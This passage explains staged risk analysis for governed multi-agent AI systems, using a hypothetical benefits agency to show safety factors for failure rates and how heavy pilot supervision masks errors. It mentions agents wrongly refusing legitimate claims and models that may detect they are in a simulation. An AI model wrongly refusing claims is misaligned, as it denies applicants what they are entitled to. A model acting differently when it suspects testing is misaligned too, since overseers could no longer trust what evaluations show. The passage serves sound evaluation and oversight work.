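In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia propose a way to connect simulations with real use. Their report concerns organisations that control all the agents involved, as the benefits agency does. They recommend four stages, each exposing people to a little more risk than the one before. The last column applies these stages to the agency.

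| Stage | What it involves | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simplified scenarios | A few agents share notes about invented claims |
| Sandboxed testing | Realistic conditions, isolated from the world | The full office works on copies of closed claims and pays nobody |
| Pilot | Limited real use with extra safeguards | Agents handle 2,000 real claims and caseworkers check every decision |
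| Full deployment with monitoring | Real use, with ways to detect known and unknown failures | Agents handle all claims, and staff check samples and take complaints |

If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before it, the organisation should find out why before going further. In the vending business, the first real month would have been the time to do this, because the simulation had no customers who asked for discounts.

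For numbers, Reid and colleagues borrow the safety factor from engineering. If a failure occurs at rate p in the simulation, the organisation plans for a rate of

p × n,

where n is larger the less confidence it has that the simulation matches reality. If 0.5% of simulated claims stall and the agency chooses n = 4, it should have enough staff to deal with 2%.

Choosing n is the hard part, though past comparisons offer some guidance. In Zhou and colleagues' study of customer service, the agent failed about 1.6 times as often with real people as with the easiest simulated customers. OpenAI's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but its worst was 21 times too low. A factor that covers the typical error can therefore be far too small for an individual failure, but if the agency used one that covers the worst case, it would hire staff for problems that mostly never occur.

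Multiplication also fails when the simulated rate is zero, because the result is always zero. The agency could instead multiply an upper limit on the rate. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that limit is about 0.3%, and multiplying it by 5 gives 1.5%. This still assumes that the failure could have occurred in the simulation. The equation in the vending machine simulation could not produce people haggling over tungsten cubes, so no factor could have made it forecast that behavior.

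A pilot lets the agency replace a guessed factor with a measured one. If agents wrongly refuse 3% of simulated claims and 4.5% of pilot claims, the factor for wrongful refusals is 1.5. Stalled claims need their own factor, because the simulation may represent documents well and caseworkers badly.

Reid and colleagues add a warning about pilots themselves: people often supervise them more closely than they will supervise the full deployment, and this can hide problems. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse 4.5% of pilot claims, and caseworkers check everything and correct 90% of the mistakes. Only 0.45% of applicants suffer a wrongful refusal. If caseworkers later check one decision in ten and are equally good at spotting mistakes, the share becomes

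4.5% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.1%,

about nine times as high, with no change in the agents. The agency should therefore record each decision before anyone corrects it, and reduce the checking in steps.

Records from the pilot can also be used to build a better simulation. After the incident with the song, Andon Labs copied the radio station's real history up to the request and had several models continue from that point 25 times each. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, although zero plays in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The copied history also seemed to make the models much less likely to suspect they were in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

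The benefits agency could copy its pilot office on the day a claim stalls and simulate the next two weeks many times, with and without the reminder. This would be a better test than the original simulation because the case notes and documents would be real. But a language model would still have to write the applicant's next letter.
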